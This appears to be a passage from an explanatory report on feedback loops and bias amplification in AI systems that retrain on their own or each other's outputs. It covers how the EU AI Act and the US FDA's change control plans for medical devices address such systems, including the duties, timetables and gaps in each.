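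Selection by quality alone may be less risky. In a preliminary experiment on the news task, Wang, Cai and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. They chose the better answer by its gibberish score alone. Over three rounds, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% with tuning and 62.5% with retraining, and the text became more coherent. These falls are within the margin of error, but the bias did not grow as it had with ordinary fine-tuning. The result may not apply to human judges, who are likely to consider an article's politics as well as its grammar.

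### Several models and several sets of users

Models also train on one another's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models, such as one that turns text into images and one that captions them, that each learn from a mixture of real data, generated data and outputs chosen by users. They measure how well each model satisfies its own users, and prove that the system stabilizes if both models receive enough real data.

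Ferbach and colleagues (2024) found that when a single model trains only on its own output, selection by users consistently brings it closer to what they want. Zhang, Wei and Zhang later showed that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. Suppose one model generates images, the other writes captions, and the image model's users prefer dramatic pictures. Training on their choices makes the pictures more dramatic, which changes the captions that the second model learns to write. The image model then trains on those captions, which may push it away from what its users wanted. More selection could therefore leave those users less satisfied in the long run. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the models influence each other and how their users' preferences differ.

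Mixing in another model's answers does not necessarily remove a bias. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a small model on an equal mix of its own news continuations and those of Llama 3.1 8B. The share of its continuations that leaned right still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% over three rounds of tuning. When its own answers apparently made up only a fifth of the data, the share rose from 60.5% to 69.9% in the first round, then fell to 67.4%. Llama's answers may have slowed the growth, but they had their own political lean and could not replace balanced human text.

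## What European and American rules require of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a rule specifically about feedback loops. It applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or serve certain police purposes, and to AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. Video recommenders, photo taggers and chatbots do not normally count as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank or employer that uses the system is the *deployer*.

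### The rule on feedback loops

The rule in Article 15(4), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. Providers must design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

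The rule does not name a remedy or set a limit on bias, so a provider could choose exploration, weighting, fresh human labels or something else. In a student working paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) criticises the phrase "as far as possible" as ambiguous and points out that the Act does not define bias. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note that other articles tie the requirements to the state of the art and accept some remaining risk. A lender would therefore presumably not have to approve every applicant to get perfect data, but it might have to explain why it had not tried a method that similar lenders already used.

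The wording is slightly awkward for feedback loops in lending and hiring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions, which separate "input data", the data from which a system produces an output, from "training data". On a literal reading, a refusal that affects only the next training set might not influence an "input". That reading would make little sense, though, because the rule covers only systems that learn.

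### Whether periodic retraining counts

Suppose a credit-scoring company retrains its model every January on the previous year's loans and leaves it unchanged until the next January. The Act does not specify whether such a system "continues to learn".

Nolte and colleagues take the phrase to cover only *online learning*, in which a model keeps updating as new data arrive. They contrast this with offline models, which train once on a fixed dataset. The January model fits neither description. A company could argue that its system never learns after release, and that it only replaces the old model with a new one once a year.

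*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists periodic retraining among the planned changes to systems that continue to learn. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act lets providers describe such changes in advance, which seems to suit a yearly schedule at least as well as continuous updating.

The wider reading fits the rule's purpose better. If the model wrongly rejects a group, the lender gets no repayment data from that group, whether it retrains nightly or yearly. Courts have not settled the question because the rule does not apply yet.

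### Duties that apply on either reading

The choice between the readings matters less than it might seem, because several other duties cover high-risk systems however they learn.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. Providers must also examine the data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against any bias they find. Records of approved borrowers alone do not represent all applicants, so a lender's model would seem to need other data as well. But the Act does not define "sufficiently representative", and Deman argues that Article 10 mainly targets bias before release.

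Article 15(1) requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, which Nolte and colleagues suggest could mean that its accuracy varies little over time. That test would detect amplification, such as a gap between groups that grows from 10 points to 15, but not a gap that stays at 10 points every year. However, providers also have to document accuracy for specific groups, which would at least put a persistent gap on record.

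After release, the provider must monitor the system and correct problems. A recital (an explanatory passage) in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* calls monitoring key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. The same recital excludes police forces' sensitive operational data from this monitoring. If that data includes patrol records, the provider of a predictive policing system might not see what it needs to detect a feedback loop.

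Deman also identifies a possible loophole in Article 9, on risk management. Providers must take measures against risks they identify from the system's intended use, but the text doesn't clearly extend that duty to risks they identify at later steps. This may be a drafting mistake. The loophole would matter most for a system that Article 15(4) doesn't cover and whose feedback loop became apparent only through monitoring.

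### Planned and unplanned updates

Before release, a high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is an update that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

A provider can therefore retrain without a new assessment if it planned the retraining and described it in the technical documentation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the description covers planned changes to the system's performance as well as to the system itself. Suppose a provider plans to retrain every quarter and, to limit bias, to release a new version only if the gap in true positive rates stays below 5 points. A version with a gap of 9 points does not follow the plan, even though the provider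 planned the retraining. If the plan mentions only the schedule, it is harder to tell whether the wider gap was a foreseen change.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes this kind of advance rule for AI agents that handle credit applications. The provider would document every change the system could make to its surrounding software, along with a fixed test for accepting each one. No regulator has endorsed the design.

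Gradual change is harder to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of a system whose behaviour drifts as it accumulates memories, without separate retraining. The Commission had not decided whether a provider can "foresee" such drift in the legal sense. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

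### Permission to use sensitive data

Quota sampling needs group labels, as STAR's face images did. European data protection law restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion but not sex or age. A lender that wants to compare its error rates across ethnic groups therefore needs a legal basis for holding the labels.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and moved the permission for this from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The main conditions are:

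- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- The provider limits re-use, controls access and applies strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- No other party receives or gets access to the sensitive data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

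The amendment extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, and specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. A bank could therefore check a credit model it had bought, and a platform could check a recommender that isn't high-risk, but the extension does not require them to.

Deman argued that under the earlier version, providers needed a separate legal basis under data protection law. The omnibus weakens that argument because its recitals describe the permission as a legal basis and bias correction as a substantial public interest. Data protection law still applies.

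The deletion rule works better for a single correction than for a feedback loop. A developer that uses quotas needs group labels for every new training set, and a bias may return after the next retraining. Deman notes that it is hard to say when a provider has finished correcting a bias that it must keep monitoring. The ban on sharing could also prevent a recruitment software company from pooling sensitive data from several employers to study a small group.

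### The timetable and the missing standards

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended permission to process sensitive data takes effect |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
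| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed uses, including credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, providers may use sensitive data to correct bias, but the feedback-loop rule will not apply to lenders and employers for another year.

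Many existing systems will have longer to comply, because the duties apply to a system released before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A credit model released in November 2027 might therefore stay outside Article 15(4) for years if routine retraining does not count as a design change. The omnibus does not address retraining here, although a feedback loop would make such a model more biased through retraining.

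This exemption is temporary for public authorities. Deman describes an algorithm that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in childcare benefit claims. It learned from data and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. A high-risk system like this already in use in late 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply.

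The standards are meant to turn phrases like "appropriate mitigation measures" into specific tests. The Commission originally asked European standards bodies to finish them by April 2025. They were still unfinished in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Once the EU officially publishes references to the standards, authorities will presume that a provider who follows them complies with the duties they cover. The Commission's guidance on monitoring is due only three months before the first duties apply, and its template will be voluntary.

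### Change control plans for medical devices

A medical device maker normally needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a device. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker seek approval for future updates when it first applies to sell the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the maker can then make those updates without a new application.

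For retraining, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The maker describes the updates it intends to make.
2. It sets out how it will carry out and test each update, and what results a new version must achieve.
3. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
4. The maker later retrains the model, runs the tests and releases the new version if it passes.

An update outside the predetermined change control plan may need a new application. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

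How well a plan protects each group of patients depends on the results it requires. For example, if a maker retrains software that detects a disease and the plan requires only that the overall detection rate does not fall, the rate could still fall for one group.

| | Share of patients with the disease | Detected before update | Detected after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 92% | 94% |
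| Group B | 10% | 85% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 91.3% | 91.6% |

The update passes even though the software now misses twice as many cases in group B. A separate requirement for each group would have blocked the update. Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", so a recommendation to test each group would not by itself bind a maker. But if the authorised plan includes such a test, it does not cover an update that fails the test.

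The test data matter as much as the threshold. If doctors ordered further examinations only for patients whom the old software had flagged, the records would contain few of the cases it had missed. A new version tested on those records could pass and still miss the same kinds of patients.

These plans cover only medical devices. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* finds that US supervisors have no template for controlling changes in AI agents used in credit.

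### What regulators could verify

The FDA sees the tests and thresholds before the first update. Under the AI Act, providers will assess most credit and recruitment systems themselves. Of the high-risk systems the Act lists, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may currently need an outside assessor.

European authorities could later inspect a provider's documents to check whether it had identified a feedback loop, set limits in advance, monitored each group and acted on the results. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these documentation duties into questions, such as how a provider tells a relevant change from a minor one and how monitoring results lead to corrections. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also request documents through the authority that supervises the system.

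Documents can show that a provider followed its process, but not necessarily that the bias declined. An inspector who saw only the data of the simulated bank that counted blocked applicants as fraudsters would have found nothing wrong. Detecting the error would require outcomes for some blocked applicants or a test set with independent labels. Logged selection probabilities would help correct estimates based on the cases the bank accepted. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but Article 15(4) does not mention any of these measures, so the standards or guidelines would have to include them.

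No authority could have enforced the feedback-loop rule yet, and no provider appears to have published evidence of complying early. There appears to be no public study of whether updates under the FDA's plans have widened or narrowed gaps between groups of patients.
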